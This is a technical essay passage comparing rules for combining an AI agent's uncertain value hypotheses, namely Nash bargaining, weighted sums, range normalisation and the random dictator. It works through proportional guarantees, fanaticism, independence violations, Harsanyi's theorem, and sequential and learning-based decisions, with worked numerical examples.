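Demski mentions an alternative, which is to raise each utility to the power of its weight and multiply the results. It would then never be worth reducing one hypothesis's utility to zero to improve the others. Demski expects this rule to have its own problems and offers it only to show that summing isn't the only choice. The formula is the weighted Nash rule without a disagreement point, which it needs because adding a constant to a utility function would otherwise change the product.

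### What the product guarantees

As noted earlier, the Nash rule guarantees every hypothesis at least its credence times its largest possible gain, provided that gains start from the worst option and the agent can use lotteries. To prove this for any number of hypotheses, we can consider a small step away from the Nash choice. Let g1, g2 and so on be the gains at that choice, and x1, x2 and so on the gains from any other option. If the agent gives the other option a tiny probability e, the gain under hypothesis 1 changes by e(x1 − g1), and its logarithm changes by about e(x1 − g1)/g1. The Nash choice already maximises the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms, so the step can't increase that sum:

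p1(x1 − g1)/g1 + p2(x2 − g2)/g2 + … ≤ 0

The credences add up to 1, so this first-order condition simplifies to

p1x1/g1 + p2x2/g2 + … ≤ 1

Now let the other option be hypothesis 1's favourite, with gain M1. No term in the sum is negative, because no option is worse than the worst one. The first term is therefore at most 1, so g1 is at least p1 × M1. The same argument works for every other hypothesis.

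The table compares this floor with the one for a weighted sum of utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Credence in the true hypothesis | Guaranteed share of its largest gain, weighted sum | Guaranteed share, Nash rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 90% |

The Nash floor is higher at every credence short of certainty, but much higher only at low and moderate credences. An agent that is 90% sure of the true values gains almost no extra guaranteed protection by switching rules.

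Both floors describe the worst case. With credence 0.2 in hypothesis 2, the Nash rule gives A a one-third chance and C a two-thirds chance. This lottery is worth 8 under hypothesis 1 and 4.7 under hypothesis 2, more than twice the guaranteed 2.

An agent with accurate credences and a genuine common scale would lose about 8% of its expected utility by using the Nash rule, because the lottery's weighted total is 7.3, against 8 for A. *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that if an agent could capture all the available information about its goals in its credences, maximising expected utility would be the best it could do, and it would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed. But the report adds that such credences are hard to specify and update. The Nash rule gives some protection against wrong credences, so designers have more reason to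 use it the less they trust the agent's credences.

Not every scale-free rule provides this insurance. The random dictator does, because it picks each hypothesis's favourite option with a probability equal to that hypothesis's credence. Borda scoring does not, because it is a weighted sum of ranking positions and so the one-half threshold applies to it too. In the three-option example, it picks the worst option under a hypothesis with credence 0.4. Even when the true hypothesis has a credence above one half, Borda scoring protects only the chosen option's position in the true ranking, and an option near the top of that ranking can still be terrible.

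The Nash rule also loses its floor without lotteries. An agent that can't randomise picks C at any credence short of certainty, and would do so even if C were worth only 0.1 under each hypothesis. In that case, an agent with 99% credence in hypothesis 1 would get a hundredth of the largest possible gain under both hypotheses, whereas A would have given it the full gain under hypothesis 1.

### A weighted sum with a moving scale

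The first-order condition also shows how close the Nash rule is to expected utility. Under this condition, p1x1/g1 + p2x2/g2 + … is at most 1 for every option and exactly 1 for the Nash choice. The Nash choice therefore maximises a weighted sum in which each hypothesis's weight is its credence divided by its gain from that choice.

With two hypotheses, this is the same as ordinary expected utility with hypothesis 2's utilities multiplied by g1/g2. The next table gives that multiplier for several menus, with the original credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and gains measured from (0, 0). As before, D is worth 10 and 6.5 under the two hypotheses, and E is worth 0 and 15.

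| Menu | Nash choice | Gains | Multiplier on hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 60% A, 40% B | 6 and 4 | 1.5 |
| A, E | 60% A, 40% E | 6 and 6 | 1 |
| A, B, C | C | 7 and 7 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | D | 10 and 6.5 | 1.54 |

No fixed multiplier can reproduce the first two rows. At 1.5, an agent choosing between A and E would pick E for certain, and at 1, an agent choosing between A and B would pick A for certain. The Nash rule in effect adjusts the multiplier for each menu until the two opposed options tie, then chooses one particular lottery between them. No weighted sum can single out a lottery this way, because a sum that ranks A and B equally also ranks every lottery between them equally. Multiplying hypothesis 2's utilities by 100 multiplies its gain by 100 and divides the multiplier by 100, so the choice stays the same.

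The multiplier also depends on the credences. In the menu of A, B and C, a weighted sum with a multiplier of 1 agrees with the Nash rule when the credence in hypothesis 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7. Above 0.7, the sum switches abruptly from C to A, which leaves hypothesis 2 with nothing. Under the Nash rule, the multiplier instead rises to 1.7 at credence 0.8 and to 3.9 at credence 0.9. This keeps A and C tied, and the probability of choosing A rises only gradually.

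The agent can't use this result to supply the missing common scale, because it has to find the Nash choice before it can calculate the weights. But the result does bear on Demski's first argument. If the true values aren't among the hypotheses, the Nash choice still maximises a mixture of wrong utility functions, so the intuition that such mixtures are unsafe applies to it too. The Nash product does rule out any mixture whose maximum gives some hypothesis no gain, because the weight on a hypothesis grows without limit as its gain approaches zero. The product is therefore a much better answer to the argument about weights than to the argument about mixtures.

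### Compromises that no weighted sum can reach

Newberry and Ord argue that a moral parliament can select compromises that expected utility over hypotheses can't. They consider two options, each excellent under one theory and "barely conscionable" under the other, and draw a straight line between them on a plot of value under the two theories. They point out that a weighted sum never selects a compromise below that line, whatever the credences and the exchange rate, and selects one on or above it only for a narrow range of both. They conclude that at least some kinds of parliament are formally different from any version of expected utility.

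Their first point holds only if the agent can't use lotteries. Take A and B from the three-option example and add F, which is worth 4 under each hypothesis. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and a multiplier k on hypothesis 2, the totals are 6 for A, 4k for B and 2.4 + 1.6k for F. F beats A only if k is above 2.25 and beats B only if k is below 1, so F doesn't have the highest total at any exchange rate. Without lotteries, the Nash rule selects F, because its product is 4 and the products for A and B are zero. But a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B is worth 6 under hypothesis 1, which is better than F, and 4 under hypothesis 2, which is equal to F. An agent that can use this lottery has no reason to choose F, and the Nash rule picks the lottery.

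It is also doubtful that Newberry and Ord's own parliament would choose F. Its fallback is the random dictator lottery, and the delegates for hypothesis 1 would refuse to give up the lottery's 6 for F's 4. At any credences, at least one group would refuse any compromise below the line, because the fallback lies on the line and every point below the line is worse than the fallback for some group.

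The second point, about compromises just above the line, is stronger. Suppose that F is worth 5.1 under each hypothesis and that the agent is evenly divided between them. A weighted sum selects F only if the exchange rate k is between about 0.96 and 1.04, so an agent that is unsure of k will probably not select F. The Nash rule selects F whatever the exchange rate, but it does so with certainty only while the credence in hypothesis 1 is between 49% and 51%. Outside that range, it mixes F with the more probable hypothesis's favourite.

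### Stakes within a hypothesis and between hypotheses

A common complaint about the favourite-theory and favourite-option rules is that they ignore how much is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt separate two meanings of "at stake". The stakes may be higher under one theory than another on a common scale, so that a mistake would be worse if the first theory were true. Or a choice may be unusually important by one theory's standards and ordinary by the other's, which we can establish by comparing it with other choices within each theory.

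The Nash rule can respond to the second kind of difference but not to the first. In the three-option example, moving from A to C loses 3 of the 10 available units under hypothesis 1 and gains 7 of the 10 under hypothesis 2. The choice between A and C therefore matters more under hypothesis 2, by its own standards, and the rule picks C even though hypothesis 1 is more probable. Option B makes this comparison possible because it is the worst option under hypothesis 1 and so sets the bottom of that hypothesis's scale. Without B, the agent chooses between A and C in proportion to credence.

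This limitation is serious when a decision has only two options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as wrong as cannibalism. This person likes vegetarian food almost as much as meat, so giving up meat seems sensible because they would lose little if eating it is fine. But if gains are measured from the worse option, the Nash rule picks meat with probability 0.6, exactly as it would if the person loved meat and the moral objection were trivial. To take account of how slight the preference is, the person would need to consider meat alongside other decisions that matter more to them.

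### Huge stakes and tiny credences

An agent that does compare stakes between hypotheses has the opposite problem, because a very improbable hypothesis can determine its choices by assigning enormous utilities. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a donor is sure that giving money for malaria nets will save a child's life. The donor also has a tiny credence in a religion according to which giving the same money to another charity would save a soul from eternal damnation. If a soul is worth astronomically more than a life, a donor who maximizes the credence-weighted sum of utilities may give to the second charity.

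Multiplying the religious hypothesis's utilities by any positive number doesn't change the Nash rule's choice. If the value of each cause is proportional to the money it receives and gains are measured from the worst outcome, a credence of one in a million gives the religious charity one millionth of the budget. Newberry and Ord make a similar point about their parliament, where a theory's influence depends on its number of delegates and doesn't grow when more decisions are momentous under that theory.

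An improbable hypothesis can still win under the Nash rule, but for a different reason. Suppose that the agent must choose between a1, the favourite of a probable hypothesis 1, and a2, the favourite of an improbable hypothesis 2, or a lottery between them. If neither option falls below the disagreement point under either hypothesis, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the agent picks a2 for certain when

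p2/p1 > (L1/K1) × (G2/L2)

L1 is the utility lost under hypothesis 1 when the agent picks a2 instead of a1, and K1 is the utility a2 still gains over the disagreement point under that hypothesis. Under hypothesis 2, G2 is a2's total gain over the disagreement point, and L2 is the utility lost if the agent picks a1 instead. Multiplying either hypothesis's utilities by a constant changes neither fraction, so a claim of enormous stakes has no effect. But if the disagreement point is terrible under hypothesis 1, the first fraction is tiny, and even a very low credence in hypothesis 2 is enough for the agent to pick a2.

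The earlier example with 99% credence in hypothesis 1 only just meets this condition. Under hypothesis 1, A was worth 10, B was worth 0, and doing nothing was worth −1,000. The first fraction is therefore 10/1,000 and the second is 1, so the right-hand side is 0.01. The ratio of credences is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, so the agent picks B for certain. If doing nothing were worth −900, the agent would pick B with probability 0.91, and at −10 this would fall to 0.02. If gains were measured from the worse of the two options instead, the first fraction would have a denominator of zero, and the agent would pick B for certain only if it were certain of the other hypothesis.

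Whether an agent should ignore enormous stakes is less clear. Kaczmarek and colleagues count resistance to fanaticism as a virtue of their bargaining theory, but they admit that philosophers still disagree about whether fanaticism is a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are undecided. They think someone almost certain of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, may be right to refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good because killing might be absolutely wrong. In that case, an improbable view determines the choice because the act would be extremely serious if the view were true.

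Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory that avoids fanaticism is open to a charge of timidity. A timid theory rules out even a tiny reduction in the probability of a good outcome, however much larger the possible payoff becomes. They add that a theory can escape both problems only if its choices are intransitive across menus.

An AI agent seems most justified in ignoring huge utilities when only the hypothesis itself supports them. A learning process that fits thousands of utility functions to limited data may produce some with absurdly large values for unusual outcomes. A weighted sum would then follow whichever hypothesis had the most extreme error. Ignoring the exchange rate between the hypotheses' utilities is much harder to defend when there is independent reason to trust it.

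Another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows that the distinction can be unclear. Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't feel anything, but because there are about ten billion billion of them, she devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving insect suffering, even though she thinks this probably does no good. Suppose her credence that insects are sentient is one in a thousand. If she treats their sentience as a separate value hypothesis, and value is proportional to money, the Nash rule gives insects a thousandth of her budget. But whether insects are sentient looks like a question of fact. If she treats it as factual uncertainty within a single hypothesis that opposes all suffering, the Nash rule simply maximizes expected value, and insects get everything. The rule therefore resists only the fanaticism that comes from uncertainty about values, and the designer has to decide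 which uncertainties are about values.

### Dreadful worst options

The proportional floor guarantees a share of the distance from the worst option to the best, so it protects little when the worst option is very bad. A case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can test this. Abdullah runs a grant programme that has received four proposals, and he is unsure whether all sentient animals matter or only humans do.

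| Proposal | Value if all sentient animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah is evenly divided and nobody has proposed the rat experiments, the Nash rule picks disease eradication. Once someone proposes them to him, the rule switches to cash transfers, the worst of the three serious proposals if all animals matter, because it measures gains from the worst option on the whole menu. Under that hypothesis, cash transfers now gain 60 and eradication gains 65. These gains are so close in proportion that cash transfers' small advantage under the other hypothesis decides the choice. The floor still holds, since 60 is 86% of the largest possible gain.

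Leaving dominated options out when setting the disagreement point solves this case, because no hypothesis ranks the rat experiments above cash transfers. It doesn't help when another hypothesis favours the dreadful option, which is the situation a designer fears most. In the next example, the true values have credence 0.2 and a rival hypothesis has 0.8.

| Option | True values | Rival hypothesis |
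|---|---|---|
| X | −1,000 | 10 |
| Y | 0 | 5 |
| Z | 10 | 0 |

Under the true values, X is a disaster and Y is a tolerable compromise. The Nash rule gives X a 60% chance and Y a 40% chance. Measured by the true values, which range from −1,000 to 10, this lottery achieves almost 40% of the largest possible gain, about twice the guaranteed share, because it has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster. Rescaling both hypotheses to a range from 0 to 1 and summing would be even worse, since that picks X for certain. But if the original numbers are on a common scale, their weighted sum picks Y, which scores 4 against −192 for X.

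The common scale doesn't have to be accurate for this. If k is the multiplier on the true values, Y beats X whenever k is above 0.02. A designer who is confident only that a unit under the true values is worth at least a fiftieth of a unit under the rival could avoid X by summing. A rule that doesn't compare units across hypotheses can't use this rough knowledge, and here the result is a 60% chance of disaster.

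The example also shows that a small chance of a good outcome can satisfy the floor. With two opposed options and 10% credence in the true values, the agent meets the floor by giving them a 10% chance of their best result and a 90% chance of their worst. Over many similar small decisions, this may average out to roughly a fair share, but an agent that makes one irreversible choice has no later decisions to offset a bad result. If there are resources to divide, the agent could instead guarantee the true values a tenth of them, but the Nash rule doesn't rank this above the gamble when value is proportional to resources.

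### Armstrong's reply about steep losses

Armstrong replied to Demski in the comments that the one-half threshold applies only if value under the true utility function is roughly proportional to resources. Many people who work on AI safety think human values are fragile, meaning that losing one key ingredient, such as friendship, would ruin an otherwise good future. If the true function has steep losses of this kind, a weighted sum will avoid causing them even when that function's weight is small. Armstrong suggested a utility function that behaves like a smoothed minimum of several features, so that a great deal of one can't make up for the absence of another.

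This is close to what the Nash rule does. Suppose that two hypotheses want different things from the same resources, and that value under each is the logarithm of its share. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent maximizes the weighted sum by dividing the resources 90 to 10. The Nash rule gives the same division when value is proportional to resources. Armstrong assumes that the hypotheses themselves contain the steep losses, while the Nash rule adds them whether or not the hypotheses do.

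Armstrong's approach still needs a common scale. If we divide the second hypothesis's utilities by 100, its share of the resources falls from 10% to about 0.1%. The Nash rule needs no such scale, but it measures gains from the worst option, so when steep losses make that option much worse, differences between the other options count for little. For example, the true values lose 1,000 units under X but differ by only 10 between Y and Z. A designer who combines the Nash rule with steep losses may therefore get less protection than one who combines steep losses with a rough common scale.

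Demski agreed that the worst-case analysis needs further assumptions, but he preferred to base them on how the agent learns its hypotheses rather than on resources. If the hypotheses are all generalisations from the same data, they should agree a good deal, which would make it hard to satisfy some of them completely while failing others. He doubted that this would be enough on its own.

### If none of the hypotheses is right

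The floor protects only values to which the agent gives some credence. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives the example of an AI whose target mentions only world GDP and human survival. No function of those two quantities will make it care whether people are happy. An agent could hold a thousand hypotheses that weigh GDP against survival in different ways, and the Nash rule would guarantee each hypothesis its share without protecting happiness.

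Armstrong proposes defining the correct values as the output of a specified procedure for working out what people prefer, and including so many candidates that this output must be among them. Demski doubts that human preferences form an exact utility function, and would prefer a method that works even if the true values are missing from the list. A very long list also leaves little credence for any single entry. If the agent spreads its credence evenly over a million hypotheses, the guaranteed minimum for the true one is a millionth of its largest possible gain.

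Near-copies can make up for this. Suppose that several hypotheses with a total credence of P are all close to the true values. More precisely, with every function on a scale from 0 to 1, none of them differs from the true values by more than e on any option. We can apply the first-order condition to the option that is best under the true values. Each of these hypotheses gives that option at least 1 − e, and gives the Nash choice at most e more than its true value. The true value of the Nash choice is therefore at least

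P(1 − e) − e

If these hypotheses have a total credence of 0.3 and an error of at most 0.05, the guaranteed share is 23.5%, however many of them there are. With an error of 0.25, the guaranteed share falls below zero. The errors must also be small on every option the agent might choose, including the strange plans where Demski expects learned hypotheses to diverge.

A weaker condition is enough if the aim is only to avoid disaster. Another commenter on Demski's essay pointed out that the true values needn't be on the list as long as, for every plan they would veto, some hypothesis on the list would veto it too. Under the Nash rule, such a veto's strength depends on credence. Suppose one hypothesis gives its lowest score to every outcome that would be disastrous under the true values. Its gain can't exceed the probability of avoiding disaster times its largest possible gain, so the floor makes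 that probability at least equal to its credence. At 10% credence, this guarantees only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster.

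## What consistency does an agent give up by using these rules?

The lotteries that protect each hypothesis under Nash bargaining also make the rule violate independence, one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. Independence requires that mixing lotteries L and M with the same third lottery N, in the same proportion, never changes how the agent ranks L against M. The rationale is that the agent may get N either way, so only the difference between L and M should matter.

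Suppose an agent is evenly divided between two hypotheses that favour different charitable causes, and value is proportional to the money each cause receives. Giving everything to the first cause produces gains over the worst outcome of 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. Giving everything to the second cause produces gains of 0 and 1. Both products are zero, so the two options tie. By independence, a fair coin toss between them should be exactly as good as either. But the toss has an expected gain of 0.5 under each hypothesis and a product of 0.5, so the agent strictly prefers the toss to either of its possible outcomes.

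The zeros are not to blame, as the two-state example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows. The option worth 2 under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2 in both states has a product of the square root of 2, or about 1.41, and so would an option with the two numbers swapped. The example's other option amounts to a coin toss between those two, and its product is 1.5. (The 2019 draft gives the base-2 logarithms of these products instead.)

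Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that independence is strictly a condition on preferences, while the Nash rule only selects an option from each menu. They therefore count L as at least as good as M if the agent may choose L when these are the only two options. In practice, trouble arises when the coin has selected the first cause but the agent hasn't yet spent the money. The causes and credences are the same as before, so if the agent applies its rule again, it will toss again. An agent that satisfies independence tosses a coin only when it would be content with either result. A Nash agent has to be built to stick to the first toss, even though its rule would reject that choice if applied again.

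The rule is indifferent between dividing a budget and tossing a weighted coin for all of it, again because it depends only on the expected utility under each hypothesis. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the defence that if many donors each toss such a coin, their donations will be divided in roughly the right proportions overall. They reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. The defence might suit an AI system that runs as thousands of copies with separate coins, but it doesn't help with a single large decision.

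Whether a strict preference for tossing a coin is a fault depends on the reason for it. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, discusses an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. A toss may seem better than simply choosing because people care about even-handed treatment, because it's a natural way to break a tie, or because it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Peitler argues that these reasons are all compatible with the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, so none is a reason to give the conditions up. The first reason doesn't apply to value hypotheses, which have no feelings about procedure. The worry about bias has a closer counterpart, and it seems to be the best reason for accepting a violation of the conditions, since a designer may distrust the agent's credences and want a lottery to limit the damage.

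### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 how little room the conditions leave. Suppose every hypothesis has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, and the agent's overall preferences meet the same conditions. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every hypothesis ranks them equally. Then the agent's overall utility must have the form

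w0 + w1 × u1 + w2 × u2 + …

where u1, u2 and so on are the hypotheses' utilities and the w's are fixed numbers. If the agent also never ranks a Pareto-dominated option as high as the option that dominates it, we can take all the weights on the hypotheses to be positive.

Adding an option worth 5 under both hypotheses to the three-option example shows why. Each hypothesis ranks this option equal to a coin toss between A and B, so the agent must too. The agent's utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for A and B, so its utility for the new option must be the same average. The same reasoning applies whenever one option's utilities match those of a lottery over others. The agent's utility is therefore linear in the hypotheses' utilities, as a weighted sum is. Peitler and Schlag say that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired, and present a new proof.

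The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but dividing each weight by the credence in its hypothesis gives an implied exchange rate between the hypotheses' utilities. An agent that meets the conditions therefore acts as if it had a common scale, even if no one intended it to. A designer who has no common scale must either give up one of the conditions or set the weights by a method that doesn't depend on the utilities' units.

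The Nash rule adjusts its weights to each menu, but this doesn't amount to taking the second course, because no weighted sum can single out one lottery between two opposed options. Peitler and Schlag use a case of this kind to prove that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfies the conditions. The conflict arises within a single menu, so letting the agent's preferences vary from menu to menu wouldn't remove it.

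### Taking the weights from the range

Peitler and Schlag look for a rule that meets Harsanyi's conditions without a common scale. They trace Arrow's impossibility result to two restrictions on the information a rule may use. The first is that the ranking of options on a menu may not depend on preferences about options outside it. The second, menu independence, is that removing options may not change the ranking of those that remain. No rule can satisfy both restrictions while also meeting the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, respecting unanimous preferences and treating all parties alike.

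They argue that both restrictions are too strict. In an example from David Pearce, someone must choose between two options for five children. Under the first, four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the first option, and without a common scale, nothing in the children's preferences between these two options shows that the fifth has far more at stake. The difference shows up once we also consider, for each of the other children, an option in which that child dies, because one toy is then a tiny fraction of the distance between that child's best and worst outcomes.

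The rule changes very little if either restriction is relaxed only as far as necessary. Peitler and Schlag call an option comparable to a set of others if, for each party, some lottery over the others is exactly as good. An option is therefore not comparable only if it would be a new best or a new worst for somebody. They relax each restriction so that it covers comparable options only, and in both cases the result is range normalisation:

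- If they relax menu independence, each party's utilities run from 0 to 1 over the current menu.
- If they relax the ban on outside information, the utilities run from 0 to 1 over every option that could arise in the setting, whether or not it is currently available.

The rule then adds up the rescaled utilities. (The proofs assume enough possible options, at least eight when there are two parties.)

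Range normalisation is scale-free because rescaling removes the hypotheses' original units. With credences as weights, it gives totals of 0.7 for C, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B in the three-option example. It also satisfies independence within each menu. But Peitler and Schlag require equal treatment of all parties, so their theorems don't cover unequal credences.

Peitler comes closer to what an agent needs, starting from a condition called no benefit of randomization. It requires that any option a rule selects without lotteries remain among its choices when lotteries become available. The Nash rule fails this condition because it chose the compromise worth 4 under both hypotheses over A and B only when the agent couldn't use lotteries.

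Peitler adds five conditions. The rule must be scale-invariant, never select a dominated option and treat symmetric parties alike. If it selects two options and lotteries are allowed, it must also select every lottery between them. Removing unchosen options must not affect the choice as long as each party's largest available gain stays the same. Only one rule meets all six conditions. It divides each party's gain over the disagreement point by that party's largest available gain, then maximises the sum.

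The proof for two parties uses units in which each party's largest gain is 1. It starts with a symmetric menu whose undominated options have gains of (1, x) and (x, 1). By symmetry, the rule must select both options. It must still select both when lotteries are allowed, so it must also select every lottery between them. These lotteries form a line on which the gains add up to 1 + x. Any other menu with the same largest gains fits inside a set of this kind and touches its line, for some value of x. By the last condition, the rule selects the points where the menu touches the line, which are the points with the largest total gain. Nash's proof also ends with a menu inside a larger symmetric set, but his symmetry condition allows only the midpoint of the line.

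Peitler derives a version with unequal weights by replacing symmetry with two further conditions. If the weights are the credences and gains are measured from the worst option, this version is range normalisation for an agent with several hypotheses. The theorem allows any fixed positive weights, so a designer still has to justify using credences, as with the exponents in the Nash rule.

### What range normalisation pays

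An agent that switches from Nash bargaining to range normalisation is maximising a weighted sum again, so it satisfies independence but loses the proportional floor. If it normalises over the current menu, adding an option can also make it switch from one existing option to another.

Suppose we add an option G, worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and 20 under hypothesis 2, to the three-option example. G doubles the range of values under hypothesis 2, so 7 units there now count for 0.35 instead of 0.7.

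| Option | Range-normalised total without G | Total with G |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| G | not on the menu | 0.40 |

The agent's choice changes from C to A, although it never chooses G. The value of the best available outcome under hypothesis 2 has doubled, yet the agent now chooses the worst outcome under that hypothesis. The same change moves the Nash rule in the opposite direction, from C to a lottery of 92% C and 8% G, with gains of 6.5 and 8.

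Normalising over every possible option avoids this, because the range no longer depends on the menu. If G belongs to the setting, the agent picks A whether or not G is available. But the designer has to list the possible options, and the most extreme options on the list determine how much each hypothesis counts. In effect, this fixes a common scale by convention. Peitler and Schlag accept that no single version suits every purpose. They propose normalising over the current menu for bargaining, where fairness depends on what the parties can achieve, and over the whole setting for policymakers, who often face a series of yes-or-no decisions and need them to be consistent. They also warn that a planner who is free to adjust the context can justify almost any choice.

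### One large decision or several small ones

Like those policymakers, an AI agent makes many decisions, and somebody has to say where one ends and the next begins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under total utilitarianism, killing one person is slightly better than letting two die, but the choice of cause matters much more. Under common-sense morality, supporting homeless people is slightly better, but not killing matters much more.

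| Plan | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction-risk work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction-risk work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny makes the decisions together, the Nash rule selects the second plan, which is nearly the best under both theories. If she makes them separately, each is a choice between two opposed options, so the rule has her toss a fair coin for each. All four plans are then equally likely, and the expected value under each theory is 0 instead of 9. She has a one in four chance of getting the third plan, which is worth −9 under both.

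Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that expected utility over hypotheses has no direct counterpart to this problem if the two issues are separate according to every theory. This is true if the exchange rate stays the same across decisions, but not if it is reset for each menu. Suppose Jenny's credence in total utilitarianism is 51% and she normalises each decision separately. Each theory then has a full unit at stake in both decisions, so the more probable theory wins both, and she kills one person. If she normalises once over all four plans, she chooses the second plan whether she makes the decisions separately or together.

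Making decisions separately can have worse results than a missed compromise. The agent in the earlier example has three equally likely hypotheses and faces three choices. Each choice is between an option worth 1 unit under two of the hypotheses and an option worth 10 units under the third, with a different hypothesis in the minority each time. The table gives the expected total, which is the same under all three hypotheses.

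| Rule | Three separate choices | One choice of a whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Borda scoring | 2 | 10 |
| Range normalisation over the menu | 2 | 10 |
| Nash bargaining from the worst outcome | 4.7 | 10 |
| Random dictator | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Range normalisation over all eight plans | 10 | 10 |

The first three rules never choose a dominated option in any single decision here, but each rule's decisions together form a dominated plan. The random dictator is consistent because it gives the same result either way, but that result is dominated. Only the sum with a fixed scale does well in both columns. Gustafsson also finds dominated sequences for the favourite-theory and favourite-option rules, and for sums of normalised utilities. This is awkward for someone who uses one of these rules because no exchange rate exists, since the objection doesn't require comparing utilities between hypotheses.

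The obvious remedy is to choose whole plans. At the limit, an agent must plan its entire future, covering every situation it might meet, before it does anything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this impractical, and they consider any way of dividing the agent's decisions into smaller groups arbitrary.

Kaczmarek and colleagues deny that it's arbitrary. On their view, decisionism, an agent's options are the plans she can decide on at that moment. No human can decide on a plan for a whole lifetime, but almost anyone could decide on one of Jenny's four plans, so she should choose among those four. Without decisionism, their own theory would permit both options in each of Jenny's separate choices, and therefore all four combinations, including the one worth −9 under both theories.

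Decisionism gives the right answer for Jenny because she knows about both decisions in advance. If she learns about the donation only after the first choice, she can't decide on a joint plan, and the coin tosses return. Decisionism also makes an AI agent's choices depend on its planning ability. If an upgrade lets an agent consider ten decisions at once instead of two, the agent could act differently in its very next decision, even if its values, credences and circumstances are unchanged. This may be acceptable, since a better planner can find better compromises, but it makes tests of a weaker version a poor guide to the stronger one.

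Plant sees the problem as a reminder that planning is difficult, not as an objection in principle. In one of Plant's examples, a student has 40% credence that reducing existential risk is the priority and 60% that relieving poverty is. She must choose between careers in AI safety research and international development, and decide where to donate. Taken separately, each decision calls for a split, but splitting a career rarely works. If her career is worth as much as her donations, she could instead work in development and give 80% of her donations to AI safety and the rest to poverty relief, which divides her resources 60–40 overall. This plan is sensible, but it depends on considering both decisions together. A person with only one set of values can often settle unrelated questions one at a time and get the same answer as from a complete plan, but an agent using the Nash rule can't rely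 on doing so.

### Keeping a bargain

Finding a joint plan isn't enough if the agent applies its rule again halfway through. Suppose Jenny adopts the compromise and begins by funding extinction-risk work. Two plans remain. The plan in which she kills one person is worth 10 under total utilitarianism and −10 under common-sense morality, while the plan in which she lets two die is worth 9 under both. The two theories rank these plans in opposite orders, so the Nash rule now recommends a coin toss, with expected values of 9.5 under total utilitarianism and −0.5 under common-sense morality. Jenny has already forgone the donation that common-sense morality favours, and she now has only a 50% chance of letting the two die, as the compromise required. Under common-sense morality, this is worse than making two separate tosses from the start.

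Jenny has learned nothing new. The rule changes its recommendation because it measures gains from the worst remaining option, which the donation has changed. The agent can prevent this by continuing to measure gains from the original disagreement point of −10 and −10. One remaining plan then has gains of 20 and 0, and the other has gains of 19 and 19, so the rule keeps to the compromise. An agent that uses bargaining across several decisions therefore needs a record of what it agreed and what the alternatives were at the time. Without that record, later decisions will tend to preserve the gains of whichever hypothesis benefited first.

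### Evidence that favours one hypothesis

A record of past agreements doesn't determine what should happen when an agent's credences change. An agent that learns about its users' values will keep receiving evidence that changes its credences, because each hypothesis about what they want predicts different behaviour from them.

The closest formal work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), considers two players with different utility functions and different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one player and at least as good for the other, with each player judging by their own beliefs. Critch proves that any such policy must use each player's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that player. It must also change the players' relative weights over time, multiplying each player's weight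 by a factor proportional to the probability that player assigned to what the machine has observed.

Harsanyi's theorem uses fixed weights, so letting the weights change is a substantial departure from it. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) presents the result as an extension of Harsanyi's formula to people who have different prior beliefs and expect to make further observations. The change of weights works like a bet. Each player expects the observations to support their own beliefs, so both are happy to accept a smaller share if they turn out wrong in exchange for a larger one if they turn out right.

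For value hypotheses that make predictions, Bayes' rule uses the same factor. It multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An agent that maximises a credence-weighted sum at a fixed exchange rate therefore shifts its priorities exactly as Critch requires just by updating its credences, but an agent that uses the Nash rule does not.

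Suppose an agent has a budget to split between two causes and thinks each is equally likely to be the one its user cares about. The user will answer a question before the agent spends anything. The answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 if the user cares about the first cause (hypothesis 1), and "no" with probability 0.9 if the user cares about the second (hypothesis 2). Under each hypothesis, value is proportional to the money spent on the cause the user cares about.

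| Procedure | Budget after "yes" | Expected share of the maximum, by each hypothesis's own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the answer | 50–50 | 0.50 |
| Apply the Nash rule after the answer | 90–10 | 0.82 |
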